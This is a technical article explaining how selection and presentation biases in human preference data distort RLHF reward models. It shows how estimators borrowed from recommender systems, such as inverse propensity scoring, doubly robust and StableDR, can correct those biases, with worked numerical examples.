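# Correcting selection and presentation biases in human preference data for reward models

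## How human comparisons become a reward model, and where bias can enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots, on people's judgements of the models' answers. It suits tasks such as writing a condolence letter, where nobody can write down a rule for what is good but most people can say which of two drafts they prefer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. A team first trains a language model to follow instructions. It then asks people to compare pairs of answers and uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives a numerical score to any answer to any prompt (the text a user types in). Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers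 more likely.

With no restraint, that last step would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, write the quantity to maximise as

r(x, y) − η · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's spread of answers has moved from where it began, and η sets the price of moving. The penalty slows the drift, but nothing in the formula refers back to a person. If the reward model has absorbed a quirk of the way the team collected its comparisons, the algorithm pursues the quirk along with everything else.

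RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and AI models supply many of the comparisons that people used to make. But the largest companies still use human comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection", and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for its Gemini 3 Pro family. Lambert calls collecting such data one of the most opaque parts of the process.

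### From a choice to a score

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. For responses A and B to a prompt x:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

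If A scores one point more than B, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of two gives 88% and a gap of three gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability, and a score of 4 has no meaning by itself.

To fit the scores, engineers minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the choices people made. For one comparison the loss is

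−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when the chosen response scores one point below. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all comparisons.

Suppose many people compare the same two responses and a share p of them choose A. The reward gap that minimises the loss is log(p / (1 − p)), so a share of 73% gives a gap of about one. Bias enters when the share reflects anything other than the difference in quality, because the formula converts the whole share into reward. If the two responses are equally good but the way the labels are collected leads 60% of people to choose A, the fitted gap is about 0.41. Collecting another million labels in the same way would make that estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

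Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same point about the mood and fatigue of raters, the people who make the comparisons. Effects that vary randomly across raters, around a stable preference, tend to fade as labels accumulate, but a shift that pushes many raters in one direction does not, even if the raters never influence one another. They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, not as a measured effect.

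### What the log holds

Logged preference data (records of prompts, displayed responses and human reactions, collected before the analysis) usually lack detail. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a typical dataset contains the prompt, the responses, a label for the preferred one and often a timestamp. It may also include rater identities. Time on task, breaks, what the rater had seen earlier and how the tasks reached the rater are mostly missing.

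LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, is a good public example. In July 2025 it released 140,000 conversations with votes (LMArena, 2025). The key fields it lists are identifiers for the vote and the session, the result (either model, a tie, or both bad), the full conversation, and some counts of length and formatting. Another field, "evaluation order", records whether a vote was the first, second or later one in its session, not the order of the answers on the screen. The list includes no voter identity, reading time or probability that the site would pick those two models. An earlier release, LMSYS's *chatbot_arena_conversations*, covers 33,000 conversations from 2023 and includes an anonymised user ID, so outsiders can run different analyses on the two releases. Since each row of the 2025 data is a vote, conversations in which nobody voted are missing.

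### One label, four stages

When a user asks a chatbot how to get candle wax out of a wool rug, four things have to happen before the answer is logged.

A program picks two responses to compare. Often both come from the model being trained or a closely related one because, Lambert explains, comparisons of a model's own recent output are thought to train it best. Suppose the prompt asks how to remove wax from fabric, and both responses suggest ironing it through brown paper. Nobody can prefer the advice to freeze the wax and chip it off, because neither response offers it. The preferred response was judged better than one alternative, which doesn't establish that it is correct.

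The interface then displays the two responses side by side. The user reads the left one, finds advice that sounds workable, and skims the other. The left response wins because of its position. This is position bias, the best-known form of presentation bias, which occurs when the way a response appears on the screen changes how the user judges it. The standard Bradley-Terry model does not account for position, since it gives a response the same score on either side.

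Next the user judges. This user has never ironed a rug and has no view on the matter, but is asked to choose and does so. Survey researchers have called such answers non-attitudes for sixty years. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for them in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One rater had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

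Such errors would do limited harm if they were evenly spread, but some evidence suggests they skew in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The scale may explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room for self-contradiction. The result therefore doesn't prove that the inconsistent raters were the mistaken ones, but it makes it hard to treat their answers as harmless noise around a common average.

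Last, the user reports the judgement or keeps it private. A user with a scorched rug comes back to press the thumbs-down button, while one whose rug came clean just closes the window. Paid raters have less freedom to stay silent, but the project's managers decide which of their answers to keep. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA built a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons. Three to five raters judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team dropped any pair for which even one rater said that neither response was valid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three scores that agreed best, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. This filtering removes careless answers, but it also removes pairs on which careful people differ, so the remaining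 data show more agreement than the raters had.

### Three distortions that need different repairs

For the purpose of repair, the stage matters less than what the distortion depends on.

Selection bias is mildest when selection depends only on recorded features. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats preference data as a missing-data problem and considers a team that picks items for labelling by their observed features, which statisticians call "missing at random". Suppose real prompts are split evenly between code and cooking, but the team wanted coding data and 80% of its log is code. Raters prefer the more technical of two answers 70% of the time on code and 40% of the time on cooking. The log's average is 64%, while the true figure is 55%. Anyone who knows each prompt's topic can correct this by weighting the topics to match their real shares, which is the idea behind propensity weighting.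 (A propensity is the probability that a given case entered the log.) A reward model that learned each topic separately would not need the weights. But real reward models share parameters across topics, and where the same parameters can't fit both topics well, the topic with more data dominates.

Selection that depends on the judgement itself is much worse. If 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 5% of the satisfied users and 20% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the log will hold 40 good ratings and 40 bad ones. A second population of 1,000, split evenly and rating at a flat 8%, would produce the same log. The ratings alone therefore can't distinguish a product that satisfies 80% of its users from one that satisfies half of them. The satisfaction rate is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it. Estimating it requires other information,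 for example from a random sample of the silent users who agree to answer.

The remaining kind is label corruption, where a comparison is in the log but its label differs from what the person prefers. The person may have misclicked, read too quickly or been drawn to the response on the left. Reweighting the data cannot correct a false label. Correcting it requires a model of how the errors arise or a second measurement, such as showing the same pair with the sides swapped.

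Some researchers have tried to find bad labels using only the recorded comparisons. Wang and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public comparison data, each with the examples in a different order, and averaged their predictions for each pair. On about a quarter of the pairs, the average disagreed with the recorded label. The team then reversed the labels of roughly a fifth of the pairs, those where the averages disagreed most strongly with the labels, and reward models trained on those pairs did better on held-out comparisons. This method can find labels that conflict with the rest of the data, but it can't find an error that most raters share, because all ten models learned from the same raters and would reproduce it.

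It can be hard to tell which kind of distortion is present in preference data. In the coding part of NVIDIA's data, the average score is −0.128, a slight lean towards the first response that is small next to the standard deviation of 1.9. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA give two possible reasons for the lean. Better models may have appeared first more often, in which case the labels are sound, or the raters may have favoured whichever response appeared first, in which case some labels are wrong. The average is compatible with both explanations, and separating them would require at least a record of which model appeared in which position.

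### What a correction should aim at

A label can only be distorted relative to some undistorted answer, and "what people prefer" is too vague to define that answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use a more precise definition from causal inference. For every prompt and every pair of responses, each person has a choice they would make if they saw that pair. The log contains their choices only for the few pairs they did see. The goal is to estimate the average choice for any pair, seen or unseen.

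They give three conditions that allow an analyst to estimate this average from a log. Consistency requires that the recorded choice is the one the person would make on seeing that pair. Unconfoundedness requires that who sees which pair is unrelated to how they would judge it. Positivity requires that every pair has some chance of appearing. Unconfoundedness is closely related to ignorability, the assumption that, given the recorded features, a case's entry into the log does not depend on the judgement. Unconfoundedness fails easily when people write their own prompts. For example, doctors ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model fitted to these data may score jargon highly for such questions, whoever asks them.

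Positivity cannot hold literally for text, because almost every possible answer will never appear in the data. Researchers can instead assume that preferences depend on a manageable set of underlying traits, and require only that every combination of traits appears. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when some combinations are rare. They computed artificial labels from two traits, truthfulness and instruction-following, and varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training pairs. On test pairs where the traits diverged, the reward models' accuracy was 64.5% after training on uncorrelated traits and 57.8% after training with a correlation of 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary held-out test would have shown little of this decline.

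The definition must also include the conditions under which people see the responses. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that interface design and rater training can change the preferences people express even when the underlying reward stays the same. There is no neutral way of showing two answers that would reveal a preference independent of the interface. The target of correction is therefore the preference that a defined population would express under defined viewing conditions. For example, one might specify adult users of a given product who see both responses in full, have enough time to read them, and see each response on the left in half of the comparisons.

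Ghafouri and colleagues would object that for some prompts there is no preference to recover, however good the conditions. They accept picking A in three contexts out of four as a weak preference that is defensible to train on, but not a random answer about a greeting. The definition still holds in a narrow sense, because some share of people would pick A whether or not they care. However, a statistical correction cannot determine whether a reward model should reflect that share.

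The choice of population matters just as much. NVIDIA's raters for science questions needed a relevant degree and could search the web to check facts. LMArena's voters are website visitors who usually judge answers to their own questions. Even with every distortion removed, NVIDIA's data would still reflect the preferences of specialists at work, while LMArena's would reflect those of volunteers. Lambert lists as an open question whether preferences from a professional setting carry over to the people who end up using the model.

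## Weighting and imputation estimators from recommender systems

Recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, had the problem of unrepresentative judgements years before chatbots did. A film site's recommender has to predict how every customer would rate every film, but customers mostly watch films they expect to like, so the site's log has too few bad ratings. According to *PUID* (2026), early methods assumed that whether a rating was missing was unrelated to its value. Later methods drop that assumption and try to estimate the average over all customers and films from the few ratings in the log.

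### The missing bad ratings

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) use a hypothetical audience to show how selection bias distorts ratings data. Horror lovers would give every horror film 5 stars and every romance 1 star, romance lovers would do the reverse, and everyone would give dramas 3. Because people mostly rate films they like, 5s are overrepresented in the recorded ratings.

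Suppose the three genres are the same size, and each viewer rates 10% of the films in the genre they love, 5% of the dramas and 1% of the films in the genre they hate. Program A predicts ratings that are off by one star on every film. Program B is exactly right about dramas and the loved genre but predicts 5 stars instead of 1 for the hated genre, so it would recommend slasher films to romance lovers. Over all films, the average error is 1 star for A and 1.33 for B. But the hated genre makes up only one in sixteen of the recorded ratings, so over those ratings B's average error is 0.25 and B looks four times as accurate as A.

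### Inverse propensity scoring

The standard repair gives more weight to the cases that rarely reach the log. Take N cases, here every pairing of a viewer and a film. Let e_i be the quantity to average, such as the prediction error on case i. Let o_i equal 1 if the log contains that case's rating and 0 if it doesn't. The propensity p_i is the probability that o_i equals 1, which here means the probability that the person rates the item or leaves feedback on it. The inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimate is

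(1/N) Σ o_i · e_i / p_i

A case with a propensity of 5% counts as 20 cases when it appears and as zero when it doesn't. To see why this works, treat e_i and p_i as fixed numbers, so that only o_i is random. Its average value is p_i by definition, so the expected value of the term for case i is

p_i · e_i / p_i = e_i

Averaging over all N cases gives (1/N) Σ e_i, the quantity the analyst wanted. In the film example, each recorded rating from a hated genre counts 100 times, and B's error correctly comes out at 1.33.

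The same weights can also be used for training. An engineer multiplies the loss on each recorded case by 1/p_i and minimises the total, instead of minimising the unweighted average.

As a fuller example, suppose a company collects feedback on its chatbot. It has logged 1,000 answers, half to coding questions and half to casual chat, and the numbers exactly match their expected values.

| | Coding | Chat |
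|---|---|---|
| Answers | 500 | 500 |
| Answers that satisfied the user | 400 (80%) | 200 (40%) |
| Answers with feedback | 100 (20%) | 25 (5%) |
| Positive feedback | 80 | 10 |
| Weight, 1/propensity | 5 | 20 |

The raw satisfaction rate is 90 out of 125, or 72%. This is too high because coding users are more satisfied than chat users and report more often, so they are overrepresented in the log. With weights, the 80 positive coding reports count as 400 answers and the 10 positive chat reports count as 200. The estimate is then 600 out of 1,000, or 60%, which is the true rate.

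Suppose the analyst wrongly believes that 10% of chat users leave feedback. Each chat report then counts for 10 answers instead of 20, and the satisfied chat answers shrink from 200 to 100. The estimate drops to 50%, which is 10 points too low and barely closer to the truth than the raw figure, which was 12 points too high. Schnabel and colleagues give the general formula: with estimated propensities p̂_i, the estimate falls short of the truth by the average of e_i · (1 − p_i/p̂_i). The error therefore depends on the ratio of the true propensity to the estimated one. This makes the rarely reported cases, which most need correction, the easiest to get badly wrong. Mistaking 5% for 10% halves a case's contribution, while mistaking 50% for 55% reduces it by only 9%.

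### What small propensities do to the variance

Being right on average is little comfort if any single estimate can be far off. When cases enter the log independently, the variance of the IPS estimate is

(1/N²) Σ e_i² · (1 − p_i) / p_i

The last factor is 4 for a propensity of 20%, 19 for 5% and 199 for 0.5%. In the chatbot example, the standard deviation (the typical distance of the estimate from its average) is about 7 percentage points, and chat accounts for 70% of the variance although it supplies a fifth of the reports. If 0.5% of chat users left feedback, the standard deviation would be 20 points. Each satisfied chat user who responded would count as 200 answers, and if four satisfied chat users happened to respond, the estimated satisfaction rate would be 120%.

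*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) points out that propensities near zero can put the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), which tested such estimators on logs of banner advertisements, warns that the usual confidence intervals assume that averages are normally distributed, which is probably false when the largest weights are big relative to the number of records.

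One useful check is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each recorded case. The 125 reports in the example have an effective sample size of 80. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends discarding an estimate when its effective sample size falls below 1% of the number of records, a rule from the statistician Art Owen.

Two simple changes to IPS reduce the variance and accept some bias in return. Self-normalised IPS divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

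(Σ o_i · e_i / p_i) / (Σ o_i / p_i)

The weights add up to N on average but not in every sample. When the estimator divides by their actual sum, an unusually large number of responses from chat users raises both the numerator and the denominator, which cancels much of the random error. In the example, the standard deviation falls from about 7 points to 5.5, and the estimate can never exceed 100%. Dividing by the sum also introduces a small bias, because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages, but this bias shrinks as the sample grows.

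Self-normalising does not correct a wrong propensity. If the chat figure is mistaken for 10%, the weights add up to 750 and the estimate is 500/750, or 67%, which is too high instead of too low. Self-normalising also does not always reduce variance. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) reports simulations in which it cut the error and others in which it changed nothing or made the error slightly worse. Schnabel and colleagues note that it does not change which model training selects, since the divisor is the same whatever the model predicts.

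Clipping caps the weights. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) uses it to steady training on limited data. With a cap of 10, each chat report in the example counts for 10 answers, which gives the same 50% as the wrong propensity did, but here the analyst accepts the bias deliberately to reduce the variance. With 1,000 answers, clipping lowers the standard deviation from 7 points to 5, but the typical error, which includes the bias, rises from 7 points to 11. With only 100 answers, the typical error falls from 23 points to 19. The best cap therefore depends on the amount of data, and a team that collects more should raise it.

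### Predicting the missing cases

Imputation fills in the missing cases instead of weighting the recorded ones. The analyst trains a model on the recorded cases to predict e_i for every case, then averages the predictions. This estimate is stable because it doesn't require dividing by small numbers, but the model must predict how people would rate films they avoid from how they rate films they seek out.

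The doubly robust estimator combines imputation with weights. With ê_i for the predicted value and p̂_i for the estimated propensity, it is

(1/N) Σ [ê_i + o_i · (e_i − ê_i) / p̂_i]

It starts from the prediction for every case, then uses the recorded cases to measure how far off the predictions are, and weights those corrections as IPS would. The expected error that remains on each case is

(e_i − ê_i) · (1 − p_i/p̂_i)

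This is a product, so it vanishes if either factor is zero: if the predictions are right, or if the propensities are.

Suppose the company's model predicts 72% satisfaction for every answer. The chat estimate then starts at 360 satisfied answers. The model predicts 18 positive reports among the 25 from chat, but there are only 10. With correct propensities, each chat report has a weight of 20, so the shortfall of 8 lowers the estimate by 160 to 200, the true number. The same method raises the coding estimate from 360 to 400, and the total is again 60%. If instead the predictions are right for each topic and the chat propensity is wrong, the reports match the predictions, so the estimate needs no correction and is still 60%.

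When both the prediction and the propensity are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. The flat 72% prediction combined with the mistaken 10% propensity gives 68%, somewhat closer to the truth than the 50% from IPS. But a model that predicted 90% for chat would give 72.5%, which is further from the truth than the IPS estimate and slightly further than the raw average.

Good predictions also reduce the variance, because the formula replaces e_i² with (e_i − ê_i)². With the right prediction for each topic, the standard deviation in the example is about 5 points. But the estimator still divides by the propensity, so very small propensities are still dangerous.

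### The assumptions

All of these estimators depend on conditions that are hard to guarantee. We write x for the recorded features of a case and r for the rating.

Positivity requires that P(o = 1 | x) > 0 for every case of interest. If no chat user ever left feedback, there would be no chat responses to weight. IPS would estimate 40% satisfaction because it would effectively count every chat user as unhappy, while self-normalised IPS would estimate 80% because it would leave chat users out. The doubly robust estimator would rely entirely on its model's predictions for chat users. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) gives a similar example in which users of one type never see films of another type, so no reweighting can make up for the missing data.

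Researchers disagree about whether positivity can be checked. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) calls it testable from the data, while *On the Opportunity of Causal Learning in Recommendation Systems* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the assumptions that data alone cannot verify. An empty cell is easy to spot in a table with a few broad categories, but with fine-grained features nearly every cell is empty, and an empty cell looks the same whether its propensity is zero or one in a million.

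Ignorability is the condition P(o = 1 | x, r) = P(o = 1 | x), which means that among people with the same features, opinion does not affect who responds. The proof that IPS is unbiased did not use this condition because it took the true propensity of each case as given, but the condition is necessary when the analyst estimates propensities from features. Suppose 2% of satisfied chat users and 7% of dissatisfied ones leave feedback. The overall rate is still 5% and the weight is still 20, but the log now contains 4 positive chat reports instead of 10, and the estimate falls to 48%. The analyst cannot detect this error from the number of reports, which is the same as before.

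The propensities must also be correct, so that p̂ equals p for every case. The doubly robust estimator does not need this if its predictions are correct. An operator whose system chooses at random what to show can record the probabilities. If users choose what to rate, someone has to model their behaviour, and the models are often crude. For clicks and similar data, a common model assumes that the propensity follows a simple power of an item's popularity. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) still describes setting suitable propensities as a major challenge.

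Finally, one case must not affect another. For example, a person's rating of a film must not depend on which other ratings exist. *Be Aware of the Neighborhood Effect* (2024) argues that this rarely holds on real sites, where people see each other's ratings and adjust their own towards them. The paper also proves that this interference causes no bias when, given the recorded features, a case's own chance of exposure is unrelated to the exposure of the cases that influence it. When the two are related, ordinary IPS and doubly robust estimates are biased.

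Wu and colleagues also require that there be only one way for an item to be shown. Position bias violates this condition because showing a film at the top of a page is a different treatment from showing it at the bottom. Weights cannot correct labels that the display has distorted, so web search researchers built separate models of what people examine.

### Tests against randomly collected ratings

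Testing a correction requires knowing the true ratings, so Schnabel and colleagues first constructed a complete table of them. They took 100,000 real film ratings, filled in the missing ones with a standard model, and adjusted the result to a realistic spread of stars. They then hid about 95% of the table, making a 1-star rating 1/64 as likely to remain visible as a 4- or 5-star one.

One test predictor was perfect except that it turned some 1-star ratings into 5s. Its true average error was 0.102 stars. The inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimate also averaged 0.102 over 50 trials, but the usual estimate, a plain average over recorded cases, was 0.011. Another predictor made the milder mistake of turning some 4s into 5s. Its true error was 0.026, and IPS again matched it, while the plain average was 0.173. The plain average therefore ranked the first predictor above the second, even though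 the first recommended films people hated.

In that experiment the team knew the propensities. When it instead estimated them from smaller and smaller random samples, the weighted estimates got worse but were never less accurate than the plain average. Estimated propensities sometimes even gave better results than the true ones, because they adjust for chance variation in how many people respond. If 30 chat users responded instead of 25, an analyst working from the data would use a propensity of 6%, and the chat answers would still count for 500 in total.

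To test on real data, the team needed ratings of items that people had not chosen. Yahoo! R3, a public dataset, has more than 300,000 ratings of songs that 15,400 users chose themselves. For the test set, 5,400 of those users each rated 10 songs picked at random. The team collected a second dataset, Coat, by paying 290 online workers to browse a shop of 300 coats and find the one they most wanted to buy. Each worker then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones.

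Weighting cut the mean squared error on the random test ratings by 48% on Yahoo, from 1.891 to 0.989, and by 9% on Coat, from 1.202 to 1.093. The two results are based on different kinds of information.

For Coat, the team estimated propensities from recorded features such as the worker's age group and the coat's colour, which requires ignorability. For Yahoo, it let the propensity depend on the rating itself, using

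P(rated | r stars) = P(r stars | rated) · P(rated) / P(r stars)

If 1-star ratings made up 10% of the log but 50% of a random sample, a song someone would give 1 star would have a fifth of the average propensity. This avoids assuming ignorability, but the last term has to be estimated from randomly collected ratings. The team set aside 5% of the test set for this, about 2,700 ratings, which the unweighted model did not use. The large improvement came on the dataset where the team had some random data, but the datasets differ in other ways too, so the gap between 48% and 9% can't all be attributed to those ratings.

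### What later work found

Plain IPS has done less well in later comparisons. *StableDR* (Li, Zheng and Wu, 2022) added IPS to three kinds of rating model on the same two datasets. Mean squared error fell in all six combinations, but ranking got worse in four of them, as measured by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen liked item above a randomly chosen disliked one. With a neural network on Yahoo, IPS reduced mean squared error from 0.322 to 0.178, but AUC fell slightly, from 0.678 to 0.672.

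A likely explanation is that weighting mostly lowered predictions that were too high overall and did little to improve their order. This helps a film site that displays predicted star ratings, but it doesn't help a reward model, because only the differences between a reward model's scores matter. AUC is therefore a better guide to how these methods might affect reward models.

StableDR tries to keep double robustness without the extreme weights. It first predicts the error on every case. It then fits the propensities subject to the constraint that the weighted average of the predicted errors over the recorded cases equals their plain average over all cases, and uses these propensities to compute a self-normalised IPS estimate. The constraint makes the estimate correct if the predictions are right, and it holds almost automatically in a large sample if the propensities are right. Li, Zheng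 and Wu prove that the bias and variance stay bounded however small the propensities get, which is not true of IPS or the ordinary doubly robust estimator.

StableDR beat plain IPS on AUC in every combination tested. The biggest gain was on Coat with the simplest rating model, where AUC rose from 0.717 to 0.751. With the neural network, however, its advantage over self-normalised IPS was only 0.0005 on Coat and 0.0004 on Yahoo, so much of the benefit there seems to come from the normalisation.

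The two safeguards in a doubly robust estimator, the propensities and the prediction model, are also usually less independent than the name implies. As Li, Xiao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Propensity Matters*, engineers normally train the prediction model on the recorded cases with the same propensity weights that the estimator uses, so bad propensities spoil the predictions too.

The same paper shows that a propensity model can fit the log too well. A model that gives every recorded case a propensity of 1 and every other case a propensity near 0 predicts perfectly which cases were recorded. But every recorded case then has a weight of 1, so the weighting corrects nothing. A propensity should be the chance that a case had of being recorded, and a model that memorises the outcomes no longer estimates that chance.

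Li, Xiao and colleagues suggest judging propensities by balance instead. After weighting, the recorded cases should have the same average features as all cases. The chatbot company could have caught its mistake this way, because with the chat propensity set at 10%, coding makes up two thirds of the weighted feedback but only half of the answers. The check requires features for the cases that got no feedback. It also covers only recorded features, so it would not have shown that dissatisfied chat users responded more often.

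Good balance or calibration does not guarantee low bias or variance. *Unified Minimax Optimization Framework for Propensity Score Estimation in Debiased Recommendation* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared doubly robust methods on a completed table of film ratings with known true propensities. The method designed for balance had by far the best balance but the worst bias, more than eight times that of the method designed to limit bias. The method with the best-calibrated propensities, meaning that cases given a 10% chance of being observed were observed about 10% of the time, had twice the variance of the method designed to limit variance.

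Their own method, UPO, groups cases by estimated propensity and looks at the gaps between the estimates and what the log contains. A second network learns the weighting of those gaps that makes the total error largest, and the propensity model trains to shrink it. They report these AUC values on the random test ratings:

| Method | Coat | Yahoo! R3 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.703 | 0.673 |
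| IPS | 0.717 | 0.678 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 0.714 | 0.683 |
| Doubly robust | 0.718 | 0.684 |
| StableDR | 0.735 | 0.688 |
| UPO | 0.749 | 0.717 |

Plain IPS adds 1.4 points on Coat and half a point on Yahoo. After ten years of refinement, the gain has roughly tripled on Coat and risen to 4.4 points on Yahoo. The corrections are worthwhile, but their ranking gains are modest compared with the halving of error reported in 2016.

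None of these refinements corrects for causes that are missing from the log. For example, a friend's recommendation may make someone both more likely to watch a film and more likely to enjoy it. If the site has no record of the recommendation, propensities estimated from recorded features will be wrong, and tuning won't reveal the error. Researchers have tried three ways to address this problem.

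Sensitivity analysis measures how much a hidden cause could matter. The analyst assumes that the hidden cause changes the odds of responding by at most a chosen factor Γ. The true weight 1/p then lies between 1 + (1/p̂ − 1)/Γ and 1 + (1/p̂ − 1)·Γ. For a chat user with an estimated propensity of 5% and Γ = 2, the weight could be between 10.5 and 39. Training against the worst case in that range offers some protection, but the analyst cannot estimate Γ from the data, and the resulting estimate is still biased.

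Another approach models the hidden causes directly. In *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give each case two random disturbances, one in the person's tendency to respond and one in their opinion. They assume the two follow a two-dimensional normal distribution and estimate their correlation along with the model's other parameters. This method doesn't need ratings of randomly chosen items, and it can handle people whose opinions affect whether they respond. However, its results depend heavily on the assumed distribution, which can't be checked without the missing ratings.

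The remaining approach is to collect some ratings at random. This costs money, and on a live site it means showing people things they may not want. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) shows that using random ratings only to tune the propensity and prediction models leaves some of the bias in place, because even the best settings of those models may not represent the hidden cause. It proposes including the random ratings in the training objective.

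Even a randomly collected test set can give misleading results. *Debias Can Be Unreliable* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined recall, the share of the items a person likes that a recommender puts at the top of its list. Standard recall scores on randomly collected ratings did not agree with scores on data where people had rated every item. A recommender that can pick out the best of 10 random songs may still do badly at picking from 1,000.

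Doubly robust methods also assume that the same pairs of users and items make up the training and test data, according to *Unveiling Extraneous Sampling Bias with Data Missing-Not-At-Random* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025). A film site with a stable catalogue comes close to meeting this assumption, but a chatbot does not, because its users keep typing new prompts and RLHF keeps changing the model that answers them.

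## Which responses are shown to raters

A team that collects comparisons for a reward model uses its own software to pick the pairs, so it can record the probability of each pick. A film site, by contrast, has to guess why a viewer rated one film and not another. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) is most likely to work when the probability of each pick is known. In this section, the propensity is the probability that the software shows a given pair of responses, or of models.

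### How software picks the pairs

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard set-up, in which both responses come from the language model about to be trained further. Raters therefore almost never see a response that only a much better model would write.

Websites that rank many language models also have to decide which models meet. Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and now calls itself Arena, could draw the two models for each vote uniformly, but that would waste votes. If one model beats another 95% of the time, a hundred more votes between them will hardly change the ranking, while a hundred votes between close rivals might. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, report that the site concentrated votes on models of similar strength. They also give a rule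 that picks each pair with a probability proportional to

s/√n − s/√(n + 1)

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and s measures how variable its votes are. The formula gives the amount by which one more vote would narrow the pair's confidence interval. If two pairs have the same s, one with 100 votes comes up about 31 times as often as one with 1,000.

Teams can also filter out pairs that look too easy, such as those that an existing reward model scores more than three points apart. This filter uses only the prompt and the responses, so it doesn't depend on what the raters would have said.

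Filtering after the raters have answered is riskier. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and the team keeps a pair only if three raters agree. All three choose A 21.6% of the time and B 6.4% of the time, so 77% of the surviving labels favour A. The fitted reward gap becomes 1.22 instead of 0.41, three times the correct value.

### When the choice of pairs adds no bias

Suppose raters see A and B together n times and a share p of them choose A. If the reward model predicts a share q, this pair adds

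n · [−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

to the total loss. The value of n makes this term larger or smaller, but the term always reaches its minimum at q = p. If one set of scores gives q = p for every pair, that set minimises every term at once, and therefore the total, however often each pair appeared. Two conditions remain. The choice of pairs must depend only on recorded features, and a chain of comparisons must connect all the responses, since otherwise nothing ties their scores together.

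Selection still affects precision. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, A beats C 69% of the time. A team with 1,200 comparisons could give each pair 400, or give A and C 1,000 and the other two pairs 100 each. Both splits give the correct score gaps on average. But the uneven split raises the standard error of the gap between A and B from 0.08 to 0.15, and lowers the standard error of the gap between A and C from 0.09 to 0.07.

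Reweighting the lopsided log to equal shares would raise the standard error of the A–C gap from 0.07 to 0.11 without removing any bias, because the unweighted estimate had none. An engineer who is confident that the reward model can represent the true preferences should therefore leave the comparisons unweighted.

### When the model cannot fit every pair

Suppose that A still beats B 60% of the time and B still beats C 60% of the time, but A and C tie. This can happen if people judge different pairs on different grounds, for example accuracy in one pair and tone in another. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, because the first two imply a gap of 0.81 between A and C and the third implies no gap. The fitted scores will be a compromise that depends on how many times each pair was compared.

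By symmetry, B's score lies halfway between the others. Call the gap between A and B d, so that the gap between A and C is 2d. At the minimum of the loss, A's predicted wins equal its actual wins. With equal numbers of comparisons, this means

σ(d) + σ(2d) = 0.6 + 0.5

which gives d = 0.134 and a gap of about 0.27 between A and C. If raters see A and C ten times as often as the other pairs, the equation becomes

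σ(d) + 10 · σ(2d) = 0.6 + 10 · 0.5

and the gap shrinks to about 0.04. Weighting each comparison by one over its propensity restores the first equation, and with it the gap of 0.27.

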